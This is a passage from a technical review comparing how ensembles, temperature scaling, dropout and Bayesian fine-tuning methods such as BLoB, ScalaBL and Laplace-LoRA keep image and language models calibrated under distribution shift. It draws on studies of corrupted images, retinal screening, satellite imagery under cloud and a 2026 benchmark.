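| Laplace-LoRA, last layer | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.157 | 0.153 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all layers | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.239 | 0.176 |
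| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.204 | 0.165 | 0.129 |

Laplace-LoRA on all layers had the lowest error on the familiar questions and on ARC-Challenge, but on law and health it was no better than temperature scaling, which needs far less computation. The last-layer version did better than the all-layer version on all four harder subjects, even though it does not model uncertainty in most of the adapter.

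That result depended on how the researchers chose $\lambda$ and when they stopped training. In a separate test, they chose $\lambda$ from the training data alone and used an adapter from a fixed point in training. The last-layer version then had an ECE of 0.336 on law, hardly better than the 0.352 of ordinary fine-tuning, while the full version had an ECE of 0.247.

Lin and colleagues conclude that Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest ECE in computer science, law and health, three of the four harder subjects. However, their comparison seems to combine figures from Yang and colleagues' two tests. Their OpenBookQA figure for last-layer Laplace-LoRA comes from the test with held-out questions, but their figures for it under shift, such as 0.336 on law, come from the test without them. Except for Bayesian-LoRA's results, the figures in the table above all come from the test with held-out questions. On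 these figures, Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest ECE in computer science and health, while last-layer Laplace-LoRA has the lowest in engineering and, by a small margin, in law. Bayesian-LoRA still has the lowest NLL of the five methods in all four subjects, so its probabilities are somewhat better overall.

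## Which methods keep image classifiers calibrated when inputs shift?

Ensembles have the best overall record of keeping image classifiers calibrated when inputs shift, especially when their members start from a large pre-trained model, but no method works under every shift. The evidence comes mainly from four studies that compared several methods on the same tests. Their results conflict on whether Monte Carlo dropout beats an ensemble and whether temperature scaling helps at all. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the kinds of shift tested and the parts of the models trained.

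### Corrupted photographs, text and advertisements

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first large comparison of methods for calibration under distribution shift. They tested temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, variational inference, and last-layer versions of both dropout and variational inference. Their main image models were ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They evaluated the models on 80 shifted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

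The table shows the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the shifted versions, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| | CIFAR-10: median, upper quartile | ImageNet: median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 |
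| Variational inference, last layer | 0.135, 0.275 | 0.106, 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but less as the shift grew. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median calibration error by about 60% and the upper quartile by less than 40%. The temperature-scaled network was better calibrated than the ensemble on the mildest quarter of the corruptions, and the ensemble did better only under stronger ones. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium and strong shift, so the ensemble's total size did not explain its advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of ten.

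On ImageNet, dropout had a better ECE than the single network, but its predictions were worse overall. Its median Brier score was 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the single network and 0.667 for the ensemble (lower is better).

Variational inference over all the weights had the best Brier score on MNIST digits that the researchers had strongly rotated or moved sideways, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. It was hard to scale, and they could not get it to work well on ImageNet. They concluded that the ranking of methods on MNIST is a poor guide to their ranking on other datasets, which is a reason to distrust results from small datasets alone.

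The study also covered text and advertising. For text, the researchers trained a network on ten newsgroup topics, then tested whether it became less certain on messages about ten other topics, where no answer could be right. Only ensembles consistently became less certain, and temperature scaling made little difference.

In the advertising test, the networks predicted whether people would click on an ad, and the shift came from replacing some of the categories in the data with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's ECE was 0.100, no better than a single network's, although it had the best median Brier score. Dropout had the lowest ECE, at 0.085. So the ensembles' lead in calibration did not extend to every kind of data, even in the study that did most to establish their reputation.

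### Sending uncertain cases to a doctor

Tests on corrupted photographs don't show whether a model would refer the right patients to a doctor. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect the sight-threatening stages of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The training set had about 35,000 photographs from the United States, and the networks were then tested on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. In each test, the model referred its most uncertain cases to a doctor and diagnosed the rest.

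The table shows results on the Indian photographs. AUROC here is the probability that the model gives a diseased eye a higher disease score than a healthy one, so it measures diagnosis rather than the ranking of right and wrong answers by confidence. Each ensemble had three members.

| | ECE | AUROC, no referral | AUROC, half referred | AUROC, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
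| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Variational inference | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ensemble with variational inference | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Before any referral, the single network had a higher AUROC in India than in the United States, where it was 0.87. But referring the most uncertain cases there lowered the AUROC on the remaining cases, which was barely above chance after 70% referral. A hospital that checked only the AUROC before referral would wrongly conclude that the model had transferred well.

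The fall in AUROC makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was. Referring half of the Indian cases to doctors raised the single network's accuracy on the rest from 86% to 88%, but referring 70% lowered it to 85%. Still, referring the same proportions of American photographs raised accuracy from 89% to 96% and 97%, respectively.

The single network and variational inference had the same ECE, 0.13, even though one was nearly useless at choosing cases and the other was good at it.

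The ranking of methods changed in a second test, which simulated a shortage of severe cases in the training data. Band and colleagues trained the networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 eyes with severe disease. Monte Carlo dropout had an ECE of 0.06 and an accuracy of 86%. The deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.15 and an accuracy of 75%, about the same accuracy as a single network. Variational inference, which had done well on the Indian photographs, had an ECE of 0.19.

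Averaging predictions can't fully explain dropout's success, since the deep ensemble averaged predictions too. Dropout was also more accurate on the familiar stages of the disease. It may have trained a better network, since the ensemble's members used weight decay instead of dropout to limit overfitting. An ensemble of three dropout networks did even better, with an ECE of 0.03.

The benchmark left out temperature scaling, which takes little compute, so it doesn't show how much of these gaps that method would have closed. When the researchers used a few labelled photographs from the Indian target data to choose the training settings, without training on them, both accuracy and the choice of cases to refer improved significantly.

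### Natural shifts in eight tasks

In the broadest comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on natural shifts instead of artificial corruptions. Four tasks were medical, and their test images were mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital system, retinal photographs from other countries, and tissue slides with different staining. Test images for the other tasks included new subgroups of familiar objects, wildlife photographs from new places, and drawings and paintings for models trained on photographs.

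They trained 240 of the models from scratch, using six architectures, and fine-tuned the other 180 from foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad data for reuse. For each task they compared five training losses: the standard loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, those two combined, and focal loss. They then applied ten post-hoc calibration methods.

Starting from a foundation model improved calibration under shift with every post-hoc method tested, and it also improved calibration on ordinary images. Model size did not explain this, since a Vision Transformer trained from scratch was worse calibrated than a pre-trained one of the same size. Some of the improvement in Brier score came from higher accuracy, but ECE improved as well. Applying post-hoc calibration to a foundation model still improved its calibration significantly.

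Among models trained from scratch without post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks. In the two tasks with new subgroups, the combination's ECE was about half that of ordinary training. Neither loss did as well consistently on its own. After post-hoc calibration, no special loss consistently beat the ordinary one, so a developer who plans to fit a temperature has little reason to change the loss.

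### Calibrating with pictures of textures

For single models, the most effective post-hoc step was adding unrelated images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, even when the task was to read X-rays. They extended the idea from energy-based calibration to temperature scaling and other standard methods.

A texture belongs to none of the model's $K$ classes, so they gave it a label that assigns $1/K$ to each. Temperature scaling then minimises

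$$-\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \ln \hat{p}_{i,y_i}(T) \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{textures}} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \hat{p}_{j,k}(T).$$

The second sum is smallest when the probabilities are all equal, so it always raises the temperature. The increase depends on how many textures there are and how confident the model is about them.

The earlier example of an overconfident two-class model shows the effect. The model gives 100 source images a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 85, so the fitted temperature is 1.7, which lowers the confidence to 0.85. Ten textures, also with a confidence of 0.95, are then added to the fit. Each counts as half right, so the fit behaves as if the model were right on 90 of 110 images, or 82%, and the temperature rises to about 2.0. On target images with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, the corrected confidence falls from 0.78 to 0.75. The model is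 now less overconfident on the target but underconfident by 0.03 on the source.

The real models showed the same trade-off. Methods that used textures had much lower calibration error under shift, but in several tasks they had substantially higher error on ordinary images. The best number of textures varied by task. For most tasks and methods, using about a tenth as many textures as ordinary calibration images was a good compromise, in that no other number did better on both shifted and ordinary images.

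Energy-based calibration had looked better than temperature scaling in its developers' tests, but Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant difference once both methods used the extra texture images. The images therefore seem to matter more than the energy formula. Density-aware calibration, which measures an image's distance from the training data, helped substantially with mammograms, worsened some methods on tissue slides and changed little on several other tasks.

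### Why ensembles need the opposite treatment

Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged random combinations of three models. With every post-hoc method, these ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results in the study, but adding textures often made them worse, on ordinary images and under shift.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that calibrating each ensemble member before averaging worked better under shift. For images without a shift, their results in most of the eight tasks supported Rahaman and Thiery's recommendation for such data, which was to fit the temperature after averaging.

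Both results make sense if averaging has already lowered confidence enough. The proof by Wu and Gales implies that an ensemble of calibrated members is normally underconfident, which gives it some protection against overconfidence when accuracy falls. The table shows an invented two-class example in which the ensemble's accuracy falls from 0.84 on the source to 0.67 on the target.

| | Confidence on the source | Confidence on the target |
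|---|---|---|
| Members calibrated before averaging | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Temperature fitted after averaging | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Members calibrated with textures, then averaged | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The first ensemble is underconfident by 0.08 on the source data but almost perfectly calibrated on the target data. Fitting a temperature after averaging corrects the underconfidence on the source but makes the ensemble overconfident by 0.08 on the target. Adding textures lowers the members' confidence, and averaging lowers it further, so the ensemble is underconfident on both.

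This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately. The explanation implies that the best order depends on the size of the shift. If target accuracy had fallen only to 0.80, fitting the temperature after averaging would have been better.

### Satellite images under cloud

The least encouraging results come from satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues froze 16 encoders, the parts of a model that turn an image into features. Eight had been pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one used random features as a baseline. For each encoder, they trained only a linear output layer, on four classification datasets. They then added artificial cloud at five strengths, from about 20% to complete coverage.

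On clear images, the satellite and general-purpose encoders were about equally accurate (85% and 84%) and well calibrated. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy over all 16 encoders was 34%. The satellite encoders' ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.40 and the general-purpose encoders' from 0.038 to 0.24, nearly all of it overconfidence. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce this calibration error.

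Ensembles of five output layers lowered average ECE slightly, from 0.40 to about 0.36 across the satellite encoders and from 0.24 to about 0.23 across the others. For one satellite encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble improved calibration under moderate cloud but worsened it under the heaviest. Some of the average gain may come from the optimiser, because the researchers used a different one for the ensemble's layers than for the single layer.

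The five members of such an ensemble can differ only a little in their predictions. They all receive the same features, and the training loss of a regularised linear layer has a single minimum, so members that train for long enough end up with nearly the same weights. Separately trained networks can learn different features and make different mistakes.

The third method replaced the output layer with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible functions from features to classes. The researchers used a linear version, which amounts to a Bayesian output layer. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. It was also harder to train, and a more flexible version gave unstable results for several encoders.

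Lehmann and colleagues suspect that the satellite encoders' features change too little when an image deteriorates. They measured how similar the arrangement of the features stayed after corruption, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. The average was about 0.82 for satellite encoders and 0.61 for general-purpose ones. If cloud hides the ground but the features barely change, the output layer receives nearly the same input and stays about as confident. This evidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and Panopticon, a satellite encoder built to handle many kinds of sensor, is a clear exception. Its features were stable, but it made the fewest confident errors of this kind.

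### Why abstention failed

Selective prediction can still work for an overconfident model if the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by dropping the least confident 10% of predictions. The gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened.

That test can show little improvement when most answers are wrong. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15%, and even a perfect ranking, which would withhold only wrong answers, would have raised it to just 17%. A broader measure compares the error rate at every possible cutoff with that of a perfect ranking, so zero is ideal. This measure rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud, which confirms that the ranking itself had become much worse.

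The reason was that the satellite encoders made more confident mistakes. Averaged over cloud, blur and sensor noise, 14% of their predictions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and involved images whose features had moved more than the median, compared with 6% for general-purpose encoders. Temperature scaling would leave most of these mistakes ranked above correct answers. The researchers suggest using the features to detect unfamiliar images, since they still carried some information about the shift, but did not test whether this would improve calibration.

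### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the size and type of shift. The satellite study shows this most clearly because the encoders and output layers stayed the same while the corruption changed. At the third level of motion blur, average accuracy was 66% and the satellite encoders' ECE was 0.17, while sensor noise at the same level gave an accuracy of 15% and an ECE of 0.69. Moving from American to Indian retinal photographs lowered a single network's accuracy by only about two percentage points. A method that compensates for a modest loss of accuracy can therefore work in the retinal study and still be far too weak under heavy cloud. Results under heavy artificial cloud may also be a poor guide to how a method handles an ordinary change of scanner.

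Training only the output layer may also explain some of the gap. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned their foundation models and built ensembles from models with different architectures or pre-training. Lehmann and colleagues changed only the last layer, so their ensembles could not correct the encoder. But the two studies also used different images and encoders, and neither tested the same encoder both frozen and fine-tuned under the same shift. Lehmann and colleagues cite work in which the fine-tuning strategy made little difference to accuracy on shifted satellite data, but that work did not measure calibration.

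Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident before the shift also matters. Hekler and colleagues found that correcting recent image models' underconfidence on ordinary images can worsen their calibration under shift. The satellite results include a likely example. Swin-Tiny, a general-purpose encoder, had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clear images (0.064) but the lowest at the third level of cloud (0.09). Temperature scaling raised its ECE at that cloud level to about 0.16. Because temperature scaling cannot change the predicted classes, it must have moved confidence in the wrong direction, probably upwards. At the same cloud level, it lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.066. The average change across encoders was close to zero because these large effects cancelled out.

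Whether a model starts out overconfident or underconfident also helps explain why several successful methods share a drawback. Label smoothing with entropy regularisation, textures in the calibration set, and calibration before averaging all tend to leave a model underconfident on ordinary images, and the Gaussian process probably does too. This underconfidence helps when accuracy falls, but only if the fall is about the right size. Fine-tuning from a foundation model, by contrast, improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted images. Roschewitz and colleagues did not compare Bayesian treatments of the weights and referred readers to Seligmann and colleagues, who tested them on large pre-trained models.

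## Does Bayesian fine-tuning beat simpler methods under shift?

Bayesian fine-tuning often improves on ordinary fine-tuning under shift, but it doesn't reliably beat temperature scaling, which takes far less computation. Much of the evidence for Bayesian fine-tuning comes from researchers testing their own methods. Two benchmarks, from 2023 and 2026, compared many methods on the same tasks, but only the 2026 one included temperature scaling.

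### Image models under natural shifts

In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues tested Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with shifts that occur in practice. They fine-tuned pre-trained models on five of the datasets. For three of these five, they used convolutional image networks to identify animals at new camera locations, classify land use in satellite images from different years, and tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell had received in a new batch of experiments.

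For variational inference and the Laplace approximation, the researchers treated only the output layers as random during fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on the shifted images. The land-use figures are for the part of the world where each model was least accurate.

| | Animals: accuracy, ECE | Land use: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 70.8%, 0.140 | 31.0%, 0.526 |
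| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0%, 0.138 | 30.7%, 0.520 |
| SWAG | 73.3%, 0.117 | 30.8%, 0.501 |
| Laplace | 69.4%, 0.053 | 21.2%, 0.590 |
| Variational inference | 71.8%, 0.097 | 30.6%, 0.448 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 75.2%, 0.019 | 34.2%, 0.271 |

The ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated of these on both tasks, although its members all started from the same pre-trained weights and initially differed only in their new output layers. Ensembles of Bayesian networks were only slightly better.

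The poor land-use result for Laplace may not apply to Laplace-LoRA, because Seligmann and colleagues sampled weights directly instead of using the usual linear approximation, which limits the damage from undetermined weights. Increasing the number of samples from ten to 1,000 raised accuracy only to 24.3%.

The results on the cell images show how misleading ECE can be. One version of variational inference had an ECE of 0.008, but only because its confidence and accuracy were both very low. It was right on 3.1% of the images, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary network (ECE 0.262) and 12.2% for the ensemble (ECE 0.071).

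On another dataset, of tissue images, the network was less accurate on images from a new hospital. The researchers made a simple change to its batch normalization, replacing the averages stored during training with averages computed from each batch of test images. Accuracy on the new hospital's images then matched accuracy on familiar ones, and calibration also improved. They left this dataset out of the main comparison because the loss of accuracy had so little to do with the methods they were testing.

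### Text models, where ensembles failed

For the two text tasks, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small, older language model, to detect toxic comments and to predict the star ratings that new reviewers gave to products. For the toxicity task, they also measured each model's results on comments mentioning the demographic group for which it performed worst.

| | Comments, worst group: accuracy, ECE | Comments, average: accuracy, ECE | Reviews: accuracy, ECE |
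|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 42.0%, 0.353 | 91.6%, 0.012 | 65.5%, 0.067 |
| Ensemble | 41.9%, 0.349 | 91.6%, 0.010 | 65.9%, 0.058 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6%, 0.417 | 91.8%, 0.007 | 65.7%, 0.020 |
| SWAG | 44.8%, 0.197 | 87.7%, 0.152 | 63.9%, 0.032 |
| Variational inference | 53.7%, 0.362 | 91.8%, 0.056 | 69.5%, 0.154 |

Ensembles brought almost no benefit. Variational inference was the most accurate method in the table on the worst group and on reviews, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning, and on reviews it was more than twice as overconfident.

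SWAG had the lowest confidence, which nearly halved the calibration error on the worst group, where every method was overconfident, but left the model underconfident by 0.15 on comments as a whole and by 0.03 on reviews. Methods such as SWAG were the best calibrated on the worst group, but dropout was better calibrated on reviews, and ordinary fine-tuning was far better calibrated on the average comment. Seligmann and colleagues' claim that methods such as SWAG have the best calibration on text is therefore too broad. A higher temperature would also have lowered confidence on all comments, without SWAG's four-point loss of accuracy. The study didn't include temperature scaling, so we can't tell from it whether SWAG achieved anything that fitting a single temperature would not.

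The researchers suspect that the text ensembles failed because their members started close together and ended up in the same region of the posterior. The image ensembles also had a shared starting point, so that can't be the whole explanation. Short training can't be either, because the comment models went through 84,000 weight updates, compared with 97,000 for the animal models. The text models had a lower learning rate, $10^{-5}$ compared with $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the image models, so they may have moved less from where they began.

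The researchers acknowledge that the failure may also be specific to DistilBERT. Ensembles of LoRA adapters had already improved calibration for the larger LLaMA-13b. In the 2026 benchmark, ten adapters for Qwen3-14B lowered ECE from 0.139 to 0.044 on one set of common-sense questions.

### A closer match to the posterior

Seligmann and colleagues also checked which methods came closest to the true Bayesian average, using samples that Izmailov and colleagues had drawn with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They trained small networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance between two sets of predicted probabilities by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences. If HMC gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a network gives 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2.

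The table shows the results under the strongest image corruption.

| | Distance from HMC | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.390 | 68.9% | 0.217 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.310 | 73.3% | 0.075 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.277 | 62.9% | 0.141 |
| SWAG | 0.277 | 69.6% | 0.018 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 0.228 | 72.8% | 0.082 |
| HMC | 0 | 59.2% | 0.055 |

Dropout and SWAG were equally close to HMC, and both were closer than the deep ensemble. But dropout was ten percentage points less accurate than the ensemble, and HMC was the least accurate. A better approximation of the posterior therefore does not guarantee better predictions under shift, at least with ordinary priors. The distances from HMC are also uncertain, because critics have pointed out that separate HMC runs disagreed.

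### Does fine-tuning have anything to teach the model?

The Bayesian Adaptation Gym, which Samplawski and colleagues introduced in 2026, compares temperature scaling with most of the Bayesian methods for LoRA adapters. It uses Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and related vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion. Four of its five authors had also developed ScalaBL, one of the methods tested. This calls for some caution about ScalaBL's rank among the Bayesian methods, but it makes their favourable verdict on temperature scaling more credible.

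They first object that fine-tuning may teach the model almost nothing on the usual tests. On ARC-Challenge, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 91.2% of questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% afterwards. In such cases, they argue, Bayesian fine-tuning uses a great deal of computation just to calibrate a model on familiar data. On OpenBookQA, where fine-tuning also added little, ECE for this model was 0.056 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.033 with either temperature scaling or BLoB.

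The benchmark therefore adds tasks on which fine-tuning makes a large difference. Accuracy rose from 38.7% to 84.2% when the model had to work out the output of a logic circuit, and from 67.3% to 96.6% when it had to match a plotted curve to one of four equations. But ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 of these plots already gave an ECE of 0.016, which left very little calibration error to correct.

### Small and large training sets

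WinoGrande, a set of sentence-completion questions, has nested training sets of different sizes. The table shows ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model on the same test questions.

| Training questions | 160 | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.119 | 0.052 |
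| BLoB | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| ScalaBL | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

With 160 questions, BLoB and temperature scaling had nearly the same ECE, but BLoB was more accurate (73.9% against 71.7%). With 10,234 questions, the differences between methods were much smaller. ScalaBL had a low ECE at that size, but it was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning (82.5% against 85.9%) and had a worse Brier score.

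The comparison gives temperature scaling an unrealistic advantage, but probably also a disadvantage. Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled questions even when the model had only 160 to train on, which a developer short of labels could not do. Yet with the largest training set, temperature scaling made negative log-likelihood (NLL) worse at all five model sizes, for example raising it from 0.650 to 0.694 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A temperature of 1 leaves NLL unchanged, so a temperature fitted on that many questions should not noticeably worsen NLL on similar test questions. The validation questions therefore probably differ from the test questions. They came from the part of WinoGrande's largest training set that the smaller training sets leave out, and questions more like the test questions might have given a better temperature.

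Very small models are a poor test of calibration. After training on 640 questions, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.016 with BLoB and 0.401 with ordinary fine-tuning. But with BLoB, its accuracy on two-option questions was only 50.1%, about the same as guessing, and its ECE was low because its confidence was similarly low.

### New subjects

The benchmark also includes the commonly tested shift from OpenBookQA to harder subjects, using a corrected version of MMLU. The table averages results over biology, computer science, chemistry, maths and physics. Brier scores are on a scale from 0 to 2.

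| | 8B model: ECE | 8B model: Brier score | 14B model: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.218 | 0.504 | 0.208 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.126 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.192 | 0.474 | 0.128 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.114 | 0.433 | 0.144 |
| BLoB | 0.149 | 0.436 | 0.171 |
| ScalaBL | 0.141 | 0.412 | 0.128 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 0.168 | 0.461 | 0.152 |

A temperature fitted on elementary science questions did about as well as the best Bayesian methods on both measures. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it had a lower ECE than BLoB in four of the five subjects, though BLoB was better in biology. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest average ECE at that size, but it was erratic. When the model was trained with Laplace-LoRA and tested on ARC-Challenge, it was right 88% of the time but had an ECE of 0.429. At that accuracy, so large an ECE must be mostly underconfidence,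 so Laplace-LoRA's good result on new subjects may partly reflect a general lack of confidence.

In these results, temperature scaling had a lower average ECE than BLoB and ScalaBL, which both learn their uncertainty during training. This counts against Lin and colleagues' argument that methods applied after training degrade under severe shift, whereas Bayesian training from the start gives more robust uncertainty estimates. But they were arguing for their own method, Bayesian-LoRA, which was not tested here and might have done better.

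Larger models still needed a correction. After ordinary fine-tuning, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 0.209 for the smallest model to 0.046 for the largest, but on the new subjects it fell only from 0.306 to 0.208.

### The same logic in a different notation

The logic-circuit test changes how problems are presented but not the reasoning they require. A model learns from circuits drawn in text characters and is then tested on the same kind of problem written as a formula, or the other way round. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.3% when it went from drawings to formulas, but its ECE rose from 0.027 to 0.119. ECE on the formulas was 0.100 with temperature scaling and 0.111 with BLoB.

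Going from formulas to drawings was much harder:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.5% | 0.108 | 0.435 |
| Temperature scaling | 64.5% | 0.111 | 0.435 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 65.2% | 0.098 | 0.401 |
| BLoB | 74.0% | 0.145 | 0.398 |
| ScalaBL | 70.5% | 0.156 | 0.434 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 58.9% | 0.036 | 0.475 |

BLoB answered far more questions correctly than ordinary fine-tuning and had the best Brier score, despite its higher ECE. Training-Free Bayesianization had the lowest ECE but also the lowest accuracy, probably below what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. With the 4-billion-parameter model, several methods scored exactly 61.3% in every run, which suggests that they always gave the more common answer.

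Temperature scaling did not help here, and for the 4-billion-parameter model it raised ECE from 0.266 to 0.293. The temperature was fitted on formulas, where the model was already well calibrated, so it did not account for miscalibration on the drawings. BLoB lowered ECE to 0.214 at that size, though its results varied a lot between runs.

### Does high entropy on noisy scans show calibration?

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions about radiology images, such as whether a picture contains the liver, then added increasing amounts of noise to the test images. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, the entropy of the wrong answers, which is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly, stayed low after ordinary fine-tuning. It was much higher with BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA,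 and temperature scaling was competitive with these four methods.

High entropy on mistakes is desirable, but it does not show that a model is calibrated. Suppose two models are both right on 70% of the noisy images, and each gives all its answers the same confidence, so confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The first model's confidence is 0.70, so it is perfectly calibrated, and the entropy of its mistakes is 0.61. The second model's confidence is 0.55. The entropy of its mistakes is 0.69, which looks better, but the model is underconfident by 0.15.

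The test would need ECE on the noisy images, preferably signed, to distinguish better calibration from a general loss of confidence. The entropy of the right answers would also show whether the model was more uncertain when it was wrong. The benchmark reports neither. It does report NLL, which penalises needless uncertainty, and the first model would correctly score better on it (0.61 against 0.66, where lower is better). On the original images, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.032, compared with 0.037 for ScalaBL, 0.049 for BLoB and 0.100 for ordinary fine-tuning.

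### Choosing which examples to label

Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled plots from the curve-matching task. In each round they trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 unlabelled plots, and added labels for the ten that scored highest.

The score was the entropy of the prediction for ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling, and the disagreement between sampled predictions for the Bayesian methods. Using disagreement should avoid labeling plots that would stay ambiguous however much the model learned.

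All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better NLL than the others, and ScalaBL did especially well. The researchers suggest that ScalaBL's small number of random directions also limits overfitting when there are few examples, which would help whichever plots were labelled. The experiment changed the training method and the selection rule together, so it can't separate their effects, and the better NLL may not come from the choice of plots. Still, temperature scaling is an awkward alternative here because it needs labelled validation examples, and active learning is meant to save labels.

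### Time and memory

Ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling run the model once per prediction. Dropout, the ensemble and the Bayesian methods that sample weights ran it ten times. Samplawski and colleagues timed these methods on WinoGrande and found them all much slower than a single pass, with no significant difference between them. Sampling did not raise peak memory, because the samples ran one after another. Laplace-LoRA was also slower than ordinary fine-tuning, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's.

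Most training runs took between 5 and 20 minutes on one graphics processor, although an ensemble of ten adapters needs ten runs. In the 2023 study, SWAG took 1.0 to 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary model, and last-layer variational inference took 1.6 to 3.7 times as long. In a busy service, running ten passes for every prediction would soon take more computing time than training.

### When the extra computation helps

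Samplawski and colleagues conclude that developers who mainly want a calibrated classifier will probably find it simpler to collect a validation set and fit a temperature. They think Bayesian methods help most when the model has little prior information about the task and few examples to learn from.

The first conclusion fits most of their results, including those under shift, but a temperature fitted on familiar data can fail, as it did on the logic circuits. A few labels from the shifted data could help there, since 16 target labels were enough to improve most transfers between domains.

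The second conclusion needs qualifying, because the benefit is often more accurate answers rather than better calibration. One of the benchmark's tasks is a set of maths problems with diagrams, on which the 8-billion-parameter model made many errors even after training on 1,465 of them. ScalaBL raised accuracy from 51.3% to 58.4% and had a better Brier score than temperature scaling (0.563 against 0.615). But temperature scaling had the lower ECE (0.097 against 0.153) and needed only 315 validation problems.

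The methods in the 2026 benchmark don't use equal numbers of labels. A developer with 160 labelled examples could train on all of them with BLoB, or train on fewer and use the rest to fit a temperature. The WinoGrande results don't show which would work better, because the temperature was fitted on 30,164 extra labels that weren't taken from the training set. The benchmark also doesn't test fitting a temperature to the averaged Bayesian predictions, as researchers have done with ensembles.

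### Free-form text

All the tasks in the 2026 benchmark are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. There seems to be no independent comparison of Bayesian fine-tuning with temperature scaling on free-form text under shift, although people mostly use language models to generate free-form text.

Other recent work does not fill the gap. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) adds uncertainty estimates after fine-tuning to models that route each token through a few of many subnetworks. It reports a lower ECE than a Bayesian LoRA method on five of six tasks, but its test of distribution shift again starts from OpenBookQA. Jin and colleagues describe one of their tests as free-form generation and keep the answer format fixed so that only the questions change. But the questions still come from multiple-choice exams, and they compare temperature scaling with non-Bayesian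 forms of fine-tuning.

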